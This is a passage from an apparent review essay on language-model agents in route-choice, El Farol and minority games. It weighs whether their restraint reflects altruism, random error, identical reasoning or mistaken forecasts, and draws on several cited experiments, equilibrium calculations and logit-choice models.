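Without a broadcast, nearly all the agents changed roads every morning. In one run, a random initial split of 21 and 29 agents became 29 and 21, and then 2 and 48. With the tip, their travel times came close to the 60.8 minutes that choosing by coin toss would give. Adding the one-sentence warning left about 96 per cent of them on one road day after day. When the researchers extended those ten runs to 100 days, the crowding continued in every group.

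Ezaki and colleagues attribute this to identical agents reacting identically. The warning discourages the switch it predicts, and because every copy draws the same conclusion, nobody uses the free space. Results from groups in which only some agents received the warning fit this account. In groups of 20 where unwarned agents saw the previous day's travel times, the average travel time was 71 minutes with no agents warned, 65 with five, 69 with ten, 80 with 15 and 95 with all 20. A few warned agents offset the others' tendency to crowd onto the road that had been quicker. Judged by total travel time alone, the group with five warned agents would seem the most cooperative.

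The effect was weaker in other models. When they saw the tip alone, only about a quarter of the agents running Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash took the recommended road. The warning halved that share and added roughly 3 minutes to the average journey for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5 minutes for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

### Concern, caution or a wrong forecast

An agent that leaves an empty road to others might seem generous. But on these two roads, consideration and self-interest always recommend the same choice. If an agent leaves a road with $n$ users, its own journey gets shorter by

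$$\frac{80}{N}\,(2n - N - 1)$$

minutes. The $n-1$ agents it leaves behind save $80/N$ minutes each, and the $N-n$ agents it joins lose the same amount each, so the combined saving to the others is given by exactly the same formula. With 47 agents on one road and three on the other, the agent would cut its own journey from 95.2 minutes to 26.4, a saving of 68.8, and the other 49 would save 68.8 minutes between them. Staying would make sense only for an agent with an altruism weight below −1, which would have to want the others to lose time even more than it wanted to save its own.

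The two savings are equal at every value of $n$, so they are also equal on average for an agent that is unsure where the others will go. A full altruist that cares about average travel times therefore makes the same choice as a selfish agent, whatever it expects the others to do, and concern for others cannot explain the avoidance.

Caution is a more plausible motive. According to *Reproducing human biases in route choice using large language models*, simulated commuters show human-like attitudes to risk. But either road here can take from 21.6 to 100 minutes, depending on the other 49 agents, so an agent that dislikes risk has no reason to prefer one until it has some forecast of the traffic.

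The agents' reactions to their own journeys do not look cautious either. In groups of 20 that received the warning, agents changed roads after only 3 per cent of slow days. The few that tried the emptier road and had a fast journey always went back to the crowded one the next day. Reluctance to move does not fully explain this behaviour. When the researchers replaced the travel-time reports with the tip and warning on day 31, no agent in any of the five runs took the recommended road, and in one run 48 per cent changed roads to avoid it.

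The remaining explanation, that the agents wrongly forecast what other drivers would do, fits the evidence best. In the run whose explanations the researchers analysed, 89 per cent of the agents' stated reasons mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road. The agents expected the others to follow the tip. They did not foresee that the others had also read the warning and would stay away too, although the prompt said all the drivers had similar information. Stated reasons are weak evidence on their own, but these agree with the agents' behaviour.

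The agents also failed to correct the forecast. When the researchers added yesterday's travel times to the tip and warning, the times showed that the recommended road had been much quicker, yet only 13 per cent of the agents took it on average. The agents did respond to travel times when these replaced the warning, and at least 96 per cent took the emptier road on the first day and filled it.

#### Does more reasoning help?

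An agent that reasoned one step further would conclude that everyone else is avoiding the other road, so it is free. But if all 50 copies reasoned this way, they would crowd that road instead.

In the researchers' tests, switching reasoning on shortened travel times for one model and lengthened them for another. Under the warning, GPT-5.4 mini's average fell from 91.5 minutes to 70.0 with a little reasoning and 74.7 with more. GPT-6 Luna, a newer model, averaged 68 minutes with reasoning off when given the tip alone, and 78 with the warning added. At its default reasoning setting, the agents crowded one road with either broadcast, and the averages rose to 92 and 90 minutes. In the one run that the researchers checked, 88 per cent of the agents' reasons under the tip alone mentioned other drivers switching or crowding, so the model seems to have worked out the warning for itself and reasoned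 no further.

### People on the same two roads

Ezaki and colleagues also ran the game with 240 people in 12 groups of 20. The groups averaged 62 minutes both with the previous day's travel times and with the tip and warning, which is also the expected average if everyone chose by coin toss. Each person's bonus depended only on their own travel time, so altruism isn't needed to explain the result.

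Many of the people reasoned as the agents did. Among those who received the warning and answered a questionnaire, 47 of 119 said they usually took the other road because they expected people to switch. Another 38 said they took the road that looked faster. These two tendencies largely cancelled out. People who followed the tip more often than others in the first half of the game tended to do so in the second half too. The agents differed much less from one another, and 98 of 100 followed the tip on fewer than a tenth of the days.

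This agrees with earlier work on human commuters. Ezaki and colleagues cite *Commuters route choice behaviour* (Selten and colleagues, 2007) for the observation that groups of people often come close to the equilibrium because their members choose in different ways. A population of copies of one model lacks that variety unless the experimenter or the model's randomness supplies it. The comparison is imperfect, because only the agents were instructed to anticipate how others would react.

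#### When people share the road with agents

In a final experiment, another 240 people played in groups of 20 that included five, ten or 15 agents. Everyone received the tip and warning. The people knew that some players were AI systems but not how many, and the agents did not know that any players were human.

| Agents in the group of 20 | People who took the recommended road | People's average time | Agents' average time |
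|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 65% | 61 minutes | 61 minutes |
| 10 | 83% | 57 minutes | 67 minutes |
| 15 | 91% | 44 minutes | 80 minutes |

The agents almost never took the recommended road, and people gradually learned to use it. People did not need to know how many agents there were to learn this. In groups with five agents, they guessed on average that 63 per cent of the players were AI systems, when the true figure was 25 per cent.

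The travel times do not support reading it as courtesy that, with 15 agents in the group, the agents sat in traffic while the people drove on a nearly empty road. If all 15 agents are on one road and the five people are on the other, an agent that switches saves itself 36 minutes. It also saves the other 14 agents 4 minutes each, or 56 in total, and delays the five people by 4 minutes each, or 20 in total. To stay out of kindness to the people, the agent would have to weigh their time at least 1.8 times as heavily as its own and ignore the other agents' time. It would also have to know that the people were there, and the agents avoided the recommended road just as consistently in groups without people.

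## Language-model agents in El Farol and minority games

When agents choose between two identical roads, they all do equally well if the group splits evenly. In an El Farol game, some agents have to stay home, so it matters who does and why. Experiments with language models usually report how often attendance exceeds capacity or how widely it varies. The payoffs, which differ from study to study, determine whether these numbers measure greed or something else.

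### Overload and what the payoffs reward

In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) gave groups of three or four agents a shared resource, representing energy, bandwidth or computing power, with room for one or two of them. In each of 30 to 100 rounds, every agent chose to go (request a unit) or stay, without communicating with the others. The prompt included the number of agents, the capacity, recent attendance and an instruction for each agent to maximise its own cumulative payoff. A round counted as an overload if more agents went than the capacity allowed.

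With four agents and a capacity of two, the smaller models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku) overloaded the resource in 53.8 per cent of rounds, and the larger ones (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) in 72.5 per cent. As a benchmark, Mori and Johnson use agents that each use the resource at random, with a probability equal to the capacity divided by the number of agents, so that average attendance matches capacity. Such agents overload the resource in 31.25 per cent of rounds with four agents and a capacity of two, and in 25.9 per cent with three agents and a capacity of one. Mori and Johnson conclude that the language models often do worse than coin tosses and that more capable agents make the system less safe.

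The agents' payoffs, however, did not reward them for preventing overload. An agent earned 1 point for going when attendance stayed within capacity or for staying away when the resource was overloaded. Otherwise it lost 1 point. Agents who stayed away therefore gained from an overload and lost when there wasn't one. In Ilami and Heydari's version of the game, by contrast, staying at home always earns the same number of points.

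With three agents and a capacity of one, these payoffs turn the game into a minority game, with one winner whether one agent goes or two. A group in which the same two agents always go overloads the resource every round, while a group in which the same single agent always goes never does. Both groups have the same number of winners and are at a selfish equilibrium, so the overload rate doesn't measure how well a group did by its own payoffs.

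Random play also cannot show altruism in this configuration. As in the minority game with 11 players, tossing a fair coin is both the selfish equilibrium and the best strategy for the group if all agents use the same one. Selfish agents and perfectly considerate agents would therefore both overload the resource half the time.

#### Four agents and a capacity of two

With four agents, selfish and considerate play do differ. Suppose that every agent goes with probability $p$. Going wins if at most one of the other three goes, and staying wins only if all three go. A selfish agent is therefore indifferent when

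$$(1-p)^3 + 3p(1-p)^2 = p^3,$$

which gives $p \approx 0.65$ and an overload rate of 57 per cent. The average number of winners is $4p(1-p)\,[1 + p(1-p)]$, which is highest at one half, where the overload rate is 31 per cent.

| Configuration | How the agents choose | Chance of going | Overload rate | Average number of winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 agents, capacity 1 | Selfish equilibrium, also best for the group | 50% | 50% | 0.75 |
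| 3 agents, capacity 1 | Capacity divided by number of agents | 33% | 26% | 0.67 |
| 4 agents, capacity 2 | Selfish equilibrium | 65% | 57% | 1.11 |
| 4 agents, capacity 2 | Best for the group, also capacity divided by number of agents | 50% | 31% | 1.25 |
| 3 agents, capacity 2 | Selfish equilibrium | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 3 agents, capacity 2 | Capacity divided by number of agents | 67% | 30% | 1.11 |
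| 3 agents, capacity 2 | Best for the group | 58% | 19% | 1.15 |

The smaller models' overload rate of 53.8 per cent is thus close to what selfish agents would produce. Mori and Johnson describe these models as 1.72 times worse than a benchmark of perfectly altruistic behaviour, although the prompt asked the agents to act in their own interest.

We can convert the overload rate to an altruism weight if we assume that the agents chose independently. A rate of 53.8 per cent then means that each agent went about 64 per cent of the time. One more agent going affects the others only when exactly two of them are already going, and they then lose 2 points in total. At that level of attendance, an agent with a weight of about 0.1 would be indifferent between going and not going. Even this weight is doubtful, because the overload rate over 100 independent rounds has a standard error of about 5 percentage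 points, and the smaller models are only 3 percentage points below the selfish rate.

The larger models' behaviour is harder to explain. Every overload involves at least three agents, so a rate of 72.5 per cent requires an average attendance of at least 2.2 out of four. If the agents chose independently, each went about 74 per cent of the time. An agent would then have won 17 per cent of the time by going and 41 per cent by staying. A selfish agent that understood this would have stayed more often. The larger models therefore pursued even their own payoffs badly, and it would be a mistake to rank them as more selfish than the smaller ones.

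All of this assumes that the agents do not settle into fixed roles. If the same two agents always go, there is never an overload. If the same three always go, there is an overload in every round, but none of them can gain by being the only one to switch to staying home, because the overload would then disappear and an agent that stays home in a round without an overload also loses. Both outcomes are selfish equilibria, so in principle selfish agents could produce any overload rate from 0 to 100 per cent.

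#### The configuration that would have been more informative

Mori and Johnson also ran games with three agents and a capacity of two, where restraint would be much easier to see. An agent that stays away can never win, because the other two cannot overload the resource without it. Going is never worse and usually better, so selfish agents all go and all lose. In a considerate group, each agent would go about 58 per cent of the time, which would cut the overload rate from 100 to 19 per cent.

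In this version, an agent can still make room without giving anything up if it is certain the other two will go, because it then loses whether it goes or stays. If it is at all unsure, it gives up some chance of winning by staying. For this configuration, the paper reports an overload rate of 29.6 per cent for the random benchmark but no rate for the language models.

### Personality prompts and the three types

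Each agent received one of six personality prompts, and the prompts had a much larger effect than model size. Four of them were tested in groups of three agents that all had the same prompt, using the larger models and a capacity of one. The last two columns of the table below assume that the agents choose independently.

| Personality prompt given to all three agents | Overload rate | Chance of going | Average number of winners |
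|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse | 25% | 33% | 0.66 |
| None (coin toss) | 50% | 50% | 0.75 |
| Contrarian | 70% | 64% | 0.69 |
| Trend-follower | 81% | 72% | 0.60 |
| Optimist | 89% | 79% | 0.49 |

Under the game's payoffs, the risk-averse group would have had fewer winners than a group tossing coins, and slightly fewer than the contrarians, although Mori and Johnson call it near-optimal. The prompt tells each agent that it prefers to stay home when in doubt, so the group's restraint was not a sign of concern for others. An experimenter who saw only the attendance record might well mistake it for one.

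Changing two sentences of the prompt moved the overload rate by 64 percentage points, over three times the difference between the smaller and larger models. This matters for comparing model sizes because, as Mori and Johnson acknowledge, their 43 runs varied the number of agents, the capacity, the model size, the personality prompts and the source of randomness together. In some runs a program reversed 15 per cent of the agents' choices, while other runs relied on the randomness in the model's output. The larger models could have had more optimists or fewer reversed choices. Mori and Johnson give no confidence intervals for the two overload rates, and say a fully matched design would be needed to isolate the effect of model size.

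The researchers then used a clustering algorithm, which groups cases with similar measurements, to sort 154 agents into three groups, which they named. The measurements included how often an agent went and how long it had to wait between successes.

| Type | Share of agents | How often they went | Share of requests that succeeded | Longest wait for a success, in rounds | Rounds in which they went and there was an overload |
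|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunistic | 48.1% | 85% | 13% | 35.0 | 74% |
| Aggressive | 27.3% | 59% | 62% | 10.6 | 21% |
| Conservative | 24.7% | 20% | 10% | 73.5 | 18% |

The algorithm grouped agents only by their behaviour, although the group names suggest motives. The "Aggressive" agents went less often than the "Opportunistic" ones and were the most successful. The "Conservative" group included 58 per cent of all agents with the risk-averse prompt, so behaviour that looks considerate may instead reflect risk aversion. Optimists and trend-followers mostly became "Opportunistic". The types largely reflect the personalities that the researchers had written.

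The paper's description of the types as tribes is also hard to support, because the agents could not communicate and did not know who the others were. An algorithm set to find three clusters will return three, although a second method did give a similar partition. The data also pool games of different capacities and lengths. Whatever its character, an agent is more likely to succeed when there is room for two out of three agents than for one out of three. Game length matters too, since a wait of 73.5 rounds is impossible in a game that lasts 30.

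The results for larger models contain a further inconsistency. Mori and Johnson report that 19 of 20 agents in one set of four-agent experiments with these models were Aggressive, and that agents of this type took part in an overload in only 21 per cent of all rounds on average. But if 72.5 per cent of rounds were overloaded, and each overload involved at least three of the four agents, the average agent must have taken part in an overload in at least 54 per cent of rounds. The two results therefore cannot describe the same runs. Until Mori and Johnson explain which runs produced the 72.5 per cent, the finding that larger models cause more overload is weakly supported.

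### Identical models that choose alike

Mori and Johnson's explanation for the overloads is that similar models see the same history, reason about it in the same way and go at the same time. They express the effect of such similarity with a formula. If each of $N$ agents goes with probability $p$, and the choices of any two agents have correlation $\rho$, the variance of attendance is

$$N p (1-p)\,\bigl[1 + (N-1)\rho\bigr].$$

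The effect grows with group size. A correlation of 0.1 raises the variance by 30 per cent with four agents but makes it almost six times as large with 50. This helps explain why the 50 copies of one model that Ezaki and colleagues tested could fill one of two identical roads so completely.

In the groups with matching personalities, however, Mori and Johnson's own measurements show hardly any synchrony. They calculated an effective number of independent agents, which is 1 if all three always move together and 3 if their choices are uncorrelated. The four groups scored between 2.88 and 2.98. A control group that tossed coins scored 2.80, and truly independent agents would average about 2.94 over 100 rounds because of chance correlations. The optimists overloaded the resource because each of them went most of the time. (The measure can miss some similarity, since the authors count the correlation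 as zero for an agent that never changes its choice.)

Agents can therefore be alike in how often they go or in when they go, and the overload rate depends on both. Four considerate agents who each go half the time to a resource with a capacity of two will overload it in 31 per cent of rounds if they choose independently. If all four make the same choice in each round, the rate rises to 50 per cent, though their average attendance and intentions are unchanged. The smaller models' overload rate of 53.8 per cent could come from nearly independent selfish agents, or from more considerate agents whose choices were strongly correlated. Distinguishing these explanations would require the attendance in each round.

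#### Seeing more of the others

Ilami and Heydari's study, whose ten-agent El Farol payoffs appeared earlier, shows that the same agents can do much better or worse depending on what they see. The agents were identical copies of Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model. By default, each saw its own history and the previous round's attendance. The researchers then added links that each let one agent see another's past choices, varying the number from none to all 90 possible links. They added up the group's points over 20 rounds, with each round counting 5 per cent less than the one before.

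| Group | Discounted total |
|---|---|
| Language models that see all the others' past choices | 125 |
| Selfish agents at the mixed equilibrium | about 128 |
| Language models that see none of the others' past choices | 192 |
| Considerate agents, each going with the same best probability | about 534 |
| The same six agents at the bar every round | about 821 |

Without links, the agents closed about 16 per cent of the gap between selfish and considerate random play. This need not indicate mild altruism, because small changes in how often agents go have a large effect on the total near the selfish equilibrium. If every agent had gone 68 per cent of the time instead of 71, the total would have been about 192. A slight dislike of crowds would be enough to cause that difference. The agents might also have begun to sort themselves into those who go and those who stay home.

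The prompt encourages going to the bar, but it also tells the agents that the group does best when attendance is just under 70 per cent. Seeing all the others reduced the agents' total by a third, although information about the others' habits should have made it easier to judge when there was room if the agents had been trying to help the group. Ilami and Heydari found that in this game agents tended to move away from what the agents they observed had just done. The more observations the agents have in common, the more likely they are to move away together.

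The total also depended on which agents could see which others. With 40 links, it was lowest when the agents were split into two closely linked groups with a bridge between them. Each arrangement was run 12 times with a single model, so the result may not hold for other models.

#### Swings in a game without selfishness

Agents also shift their choices in the same direction at the same time when they share a goal. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) uses a game in which the players' numbers have to add up to a hidden target. Players can't see each other's numbers. After each round, they all learn whether the total was too high or too low, and in some games by how much. They succeed or fail as a group, so self-interest and altruism don't conflict.

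As in El Farol, the task is hard because the right response depends on how many others respond. If three players learn that their total is 30 too low and each adds 30, the next total is 60 too high. For every 10 points of error, groups of people corrected by about 8 on average and groups of language models by about 14. The models usually adjusted in the right direction but overshot.

People also used a simple remedy that the models rarely tried, keeping their number the same. In groups of 10 to 17 players who were told the size of the error, 19 per cent of people kept the same number for a whole game, but no language model did so in any condition. The models kept changing their numbers even as the total approached the target, while people in medium and large groups changed theirs less and less.

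Groups that combined different models had the same trouble, so similarity between copies cannot be the whole explanation. The models may share a tendency to react to every piece of feedback. Maini and colleagues reduced this tendency in one model by training the model to keep its number more often. A similar tendency in an El Farol game would make attendance swing regardless of how much the agents cared about one another.

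People also produce such swings. According to Mori and Johnson, the human players in a 2007 study of congestion games by Chmura and Pitz swung back and forth, often reached extremes and rarely settled at a Nash equilibrium. Kets observes that human groups in these games often come close to equilibrium. The two findings can both be true, because average attendance can be near its equilibrium level while individual rounds are far from it. Since both models and people produce swings, a comparison between them needs to look at the swings' size and timing, as Maini and colleagues did.

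### The minority game in a test of social behaviour

A minority game is also part of *M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a broader test of how models treat others, which put 11 models and 50 people through 24 games. In each of the minority game's 30 rounds, five players choose between two sides, and each player on the less popular side earns 1 point. The test has a version without messages and one in which players can send them before they choose.

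Five players do best as a group when they split two and three, which gives two winners. Coin tosses give 1.56 winners on average, and, as in other minority games, no group could do better without a way to agree on roles. A silent group's shortfall from two winners therefore measures coordination. If players can exchange messages, they could agree to take turns, and a player who knowingly accepted the losing side for the sake of fairness might be showing some consideration.

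The scoring does not reward this. Xie and colleagues give equal weight to four behavioural measures: how often a player wins, how accurately it predicts the others, how efficient its payoff is, and how rarely it switches sides. The winners can change between rounds only if at least one of the five players switches. If one player switches each round, the group's average behavioural score is 5 points out of 100 lower than under the unfair arrangement in which nobody switches and the same two players always win.

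The instructions also make it unsafe to conclude that the agents are selfish. They tell each agent to maximise its own total payoff and to explain why its choice does so. A second model then rates the explanation for signs of selfish or considerate motives, but an agent that gives a self-interested reason is only answering the question it was asked. The main results table also reports a single average over the minority game and five other group games, which does not show how any model behaved in the minority game itself.

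### Agents without a goal

Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, did not specify their agents' goal. They placed 20 GPT-4o agents on a 50-by-50 grid with a 10-by-10 bar in the centre. At each of 1,000 steps, an agent could move one square or stay put, write a short memory for its next step, and send a message to agents within a distance of five. Agents inside the bar could not exchange messages with agents outside it.

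The prompt described the place and the other agents but did not mention points or a task. Agents inside the bar were also told whether it was comfortable or crowded. The bar became crowded once 12 agents were inside, but the prompt did not reveal that number or the current attendance. Most agents headed for the bar anyway. In all ten runs, attendance rose and then settled slightly above the threshold.

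With 13 agents inside, nobody is comfortable, and two departures would make the bar pleasant for the other 11. This is a poor result if only comfort matters, but the agents may also have valued company. Their messages from inside the bar were enthusiastic, sometimes despite the crowd. Since there are no payoffs, there is no selfish equilibrium or system optimum to measure against, and it isn't possible to say whether the agents who stayed were putting themselves first.

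#### Did the agents make room?

Across the ten runs, agents inside the bar chose "stay" in 76.5 per cent of steps when it was comfortable and 42.4 per cent when it was crowded. The others moved one square, which may not have taken them out of the bar, though Takata and colleagues found that agents in a crowd tended to head outwards. Self-interest is enough to explain this behaviour, because the prompt had just told these agents that they were uncomfortable.

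Among agents outside the bar, the share choosing "stay" was 39.0 per cent when the bar was uncrowded and 81.2 per cent when it was crowded. Takata and colleagues interpret this as waiting for conditions to improve, but agents outside received no information about crowding or messages from those inside, and could learn of it only from an agent that had left. Timing may be a better explanation. The bar was usually uncrowded early in a run, when most agents outside were still walking towards it, and crowded later, when many of those outside had formed groups and were waiting for one another.

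Agents that had been inside longer before the bar filled up were more likely to stay. Departures fell around the time hashtags such as "#positivity" first appeared in the messages, but the decline began a few steps earlier, so the hashtags probably did not cause it. When a library replaced the bar, agents mostly walked in individually, without gathering in groups first, and the word "together" was much less prominent in their messages. Much of the agents' behaviour in the bar therefore seems to reflect what the model had learned about bars.

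Earlier tests without messages found less social behavior. Takata and colleagues cite GAMA-Bench, a 2025 set of multi-player games for language models, and describe the typical result as isolated, risk-averse play focused on each agent's own outcome. In El Farol games with payoffs, risk aversion keeps agents at home and can easily be mistaken for restraint. Mori and Johnson's agents erred in the opposite direction. Such different results would be hard to reduce to a single level of altruism.

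#### The agent that left to make space

One agent, Agent 18, gave the others' benefit as a reason for leaving. When the bar was crowded, it announced that it would move to a square just outside "to create more space", encouraged the others to support one another, and then left. Takata and colleagues report that Agent 18 consistently behaved this way, while most of the others pursued their own enjoyment. They consider this a spontaneous altruistic role.

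The case has some value as evidence because no instruction asked the agent to be helpful or selfish, its stated reason mentioned the others, and its action matched that reason. In the Braess network, by contrast, none of the eight summaries of agents' reasoning mentioned concern for other drivers. If the agent's behaviour really was consistent, its stated reason is also less likely to have been a chance remark.

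But the agent may not have given anything up. The bar was uncomfortable, so leaving also relieved its own discomfort, and it stayed close enough to return in one step. Leaving may not have helped the others either. One departure makes the bar comfortable only if exactly 12 agents are inside, and the agent had no way of knowing the number. A mistaken attempt to help would still be altruistic in intention, but the only evidence of that intention is the agent's words. The model generated those words together with the move, and polite reasons for leaving a crowded bar are common in text written by people.

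The researchers also selected Agent 18 after the fact, from 20 agents with identical models and prompts. They do not report how many agents gave similar reasons, or how many gave them and then stayed. Memory may partly explain Agent 18's consistency. At each step it read the note it had written at the previous step, so once it had described itself as an agent that makes space for others, that description could have led it to continue in that role.

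In an additional run with different starting positions, several groups discussed the matter and left together, which made the bar comfortable for those who remained. This is better evidence that the agents could coordinate, since a group can relieve a crowd where a single agent often cannot. Takata and colleagues add that the groups outside enjoyed their conversations. If so, leaving required no sacrifice from them either. Altruism would be more convincingly shown if an agent gave up its place in a comfortable bar so that another could come in.

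## Random choice and selfish learning that resemble altruism

Suppose the 18 agents in the Braess network ignore the costs and pick one of the three routes at random. On average, six take the bridge route and six take each outer route. The total cost averages 5,480 once variation in the split between rounds is included, so random choice closes 89 per cent of the gap between the selfish equilibrium and the system optimum. Fully considerate agents who cannot agree on roles would close only 93 per cent. An analyst who took the random choices as deliberate would infer an altruism weight of about 0.76, although the agents give no weight to others' costs.

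The score is so high because all 18 agents take the bridge route in the selfish equilibrium, and a mistake can only move an agent off it. Even if each agent picks at random in only one round out of ten and otherwise takes the bridge route, the group closes 14 per cent of the gap. Pigou's two roads have the same weakness, since agents who choose by tossing a coin produce the optimal split.

Mistakes can also make a group look spiteful, by raising total travel time above what selfish choices would produce. On the two roads that Liu and colleagues used, the selfish equilibrium has 15 of 40 agents on the first road, and the optimum has 12 or 13. Choosing by coin toss puts 20 there on average and raises the total from 2,600 minutes at equilibrium to 2,840.

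### Logit choice and quantal response equilibrium

Uniform random choice is a crude model of error, because agents usually make cheap mistakes more often than expensive ones. The logit formula allows for this. An agent takes route $r$ with probability

$$P_r = \frac{e^{-c_r/\mu}}{\sum_s e^{-c_s/\mu}},$$

where $c_r$ is the cost it expects on that route and $\mu$ is an error parameter measured in points. If $\mu$ is close to zero, the agent almost always takes the cheapest route, and if $\mu$ is very large, it picks at random. With $\mu = 20$, it takes a route that costs 20 points more than another about 37 per cent as often.

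The expected costs depend on the other agents, who make mistakes too. In a quantal response equilibrium, which the economists Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey proposed in 1995, every player's choice probabilities follow from the costs that everyone's choice probabilities produce. In the 18-player Braess network, let $q$ be the probability that an agent takes a given outer route. Taking an outer route instead of the bridge route then costs the agent $30 + 170q$ extra points on average, so for selfish agents

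$$\ln\frac{1-2q}{q} = \frac{30 + 170q}{\mu}.$$

The last column below gives the altruism weight that an analyst would infer by assuming that the agents made no mistakes.

| Error parameter $\mu$, in points | Average on the bridge route | Share of the gap closed | Altruism weight wrongly inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 0% | below 0.18 |
| 10 | 17.0 | 12% | 0.21 |
| 20 | 14.9 | 35% | 0.29 |
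| 50 | 11.4 | 64% | 0.44 |
| 100 | 9.1 | 78% | 0.56 |
| Infinite | 6 | 89% | 0.76 |

Selfish agents with $\mu = 20$ come very close to the average of 14.82 that Rapoport and colleagues found with students, so that average gives no reason to assume altruism. The match doesn't prove that the students were selfish and slightly careless, because they were also learning during the early rounds, and a fitted $\mu$ would include the effect of that learning.

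Logit errors cannot explain every result. Selfish agents who make such errors always take the bridge route more often than either outer route, so on average at least six of them use it. In one group of GPT-4o agents, the average was 4.74, so something other than independent mistakes contributed, such as the habit of moving together to whichever route had been empty.

### Separating altruism from noise in public-goods games

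Economists had the same problem with public-goods games, in which people can keep money or put it into a common pool that benefits the whole group. People contribute more when each contribution is worth more to everyone. But a higher return both lowers the contributor's net cost and raises the benefit to others, so the extra contributions could come from carelessness or from concern for others.

*Private costs and public benefits* (Goeree, Holt and Laury, 2002) varied the cost to the giver and the benefit to others separately. Each of 32 students decided ten times how many of 25 tokens to give away. A token was worth 5 cents if kept. If given, it returned 2 or 4 cents to the giver, for a net cost of 3 cents or 1 cent, and paid each of the other group members between 2 and 12 cents. The students learned nothing about the others' choices between decisions, and a die determined which decision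 would count for money, so they had little reason to give in the hope of getting something back.

| Group size | Net cost to the giver of one token | Gain to each other member | Average number of tokens given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 cent | 2 cents | 6.7 |
| 2 | 1 cent | 4 cents | 12.4 |
| 2 | 1 cent | 6 cents | 11.7 |
| 2 | 1 cent | 12 cents | 14.5 |
| 2 | 3 cents | 6 cents | 7.7 |
| 4 | 1 cent | 2 cents | 10.7 |
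| 4 | 1 cent | 4 cents | 10.6 |
| 4 | 1 cent | 6 cents | 14.3 |
| 4 | 3 cents | 2 cents | 4.9 |
| 4 | 3 cents | 6 cents | 10.5 |

The giver's cost is the same in the first four rows, so selfish students making logit errors would give the same amount in all of them. The actual amount given more than doubled as the other person's gain rose from 2 to 12 cents, which is evidence of concern for others. The large effect of the giver's own cost suggests noise, because a student with a fixed altruism weight who made no mistakes would give everything or nothing, depending on whether the weighted benefit exceeded the cost.

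Goeree and colleagues then fitted both parameters to all the choices at once. The altruism weight was 0.10, so a typical student would give up at most 10 cents for another person to gain a dollar. The error parameter was 19 cents. With errors that large, a completely selfish student would still have given 9.6 tokens on average at a cost of 1 cent and 5.4 at a cost of 3 cents. Noise therefore accounts for most of the giving in many rows of the table, and an analyst who ignored it would greatly overestimate the students' generosity.

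They also tested whether students enjoyed giving regardless of how much it helped. A model with this "warm glow" fitted the data worse than the model with altruism, and adding warm glow to the altruism model made no significant difference.

They also found that, at a cost of 3 cents, students gave 7.7 tokens when one person gained 6 cents but only 4.9 when three people gained 2 cents each, although the total benefit was the same. The benefit of leaving a congestible link is spread over as many as 17 others, so people may show less concern for others there than in a two-person game.

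### The same method on a road network

In the Braess network, an agent that leaves a congestible link expects to save the others $170(1-q)$ points in total. Adding an altruism weight $w$ to the logit condition gives

$$\ln\frac{1-2q}{q} = \frac{30 + 170q - 170\,w\,(1-q)}{\mu}.$$

A single observed average can't determine both the altruism weight and the error parameter, because different combinations of the two can produce the same average. For example, when GPT-4o agents received a summary of payoffs and everyone's choices, an average of 10.88 of them took the bridge route. A weight of 0 with an error parameter of 57 fits that average exactly, as does a weight of 0.2 with an error parameter of 33, a weight of 0.4 with 8, or a weight of 0.47 with no errors.

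To tell these apart, an experimenter can change the game in two ways. The first is to raise the cost of both fixed-cost links, which raises the agent's cost of leaving a congestible link but doesn't change the benefit to others for any given traffic. The strength of the agents' reaction identifies $\mu$. The second is to raise the benefit to others without changing the agent's own cost. The experimenter can do this by adding bystanders, travellers who must use a congestible link and incur its cost but don't add to it. An agent that leaves now saves each bystander 10 points too, and only an agent with some concern for others has a reason to respond. Making the congestible links steeper would not work, because it would also change the agent's own cost.

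The table applies both changes to two populations that look identical in the original network.

| Network | Selfish, many errors ($w=0$, $\mu=57$) | Considerate, few errors ($w=0.4$, $\mu=8$) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.9 on the bridge route | 10.9 |
| Fixed-cost links raised from 210 to 260 | 13.5 | 16.2 |
| Ten bystanders on each congestible link | 10.9 | 6.2 |

Both populations respond to their own costs, so it takes the bystanders to tell them apart. The calculation assumes that the agents understand the rules and foresee the average traffic, but real agents may do neither.

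With language models, the experimenter controls part of the randomness by setting the sampling temperature. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) fits the logit formula to models' choices and notes that the fitted parameter, $\mu$, mixes the model's preferences with this temperature. The parameter also depends on the units of cost. If an experimenter multiplied all the costs by ten and the agents behaved as before, the fitted $\mu$ would be ten times as large. The altruism weight has no units, so it is easier to compare between games. Rerunning a game at a lower temperature would show how much of the restraint came from sampling, but it would not remove mistakes that the model makes every time.

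Researchers have started to estimate language models' concern for others and their decision errors together. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) uses a public-goods game and two games about shared resources and collective risk. Its model weights the agent's own payoff, the others' payoffs, inequality and the environment. It also allows for several kinds of imperfect choice: discounting the future, looking only one step ahead in some decisions, choosing imprecisely, repeating the last action, and occasionally ignoring the payoffs. Fitting the preferences and imperfections together predicted new choices better than assuming that the language models planned optimally. None of the three games involves routes, but the terms for imperfect choice would be useful in routing games. Without them, an agent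 that took an outer route once and tends to repeat itself could be mistaken for a consistent altruist.

### Selfish learners that beat the equilibrium

Agents can also stay away from the selfish equilibrium because they are still learning. In *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning* (Carissimo, Nagler and Nax, 2025), 100 simulated agents repeatedly choose a route through a Braess network. Travel time on each congestible link equals the share of agents using it, and travel time on each fixed link is 1. Each agent's total travel time is 2 if everyone takes the bridge route, but 1.5 if the agents split evenly between the two outer routes.

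The agents use Q-learning, a simple form of learning by trial and error. Each keeps an estimate $Q$ of the cost of every route. It takes the route with the lowest estimate, except that in one round out of 100 it picks at random. It then moves the estimate for the route it took towards the cost $c$ it has just paid:

$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha\,(c - Q).$$

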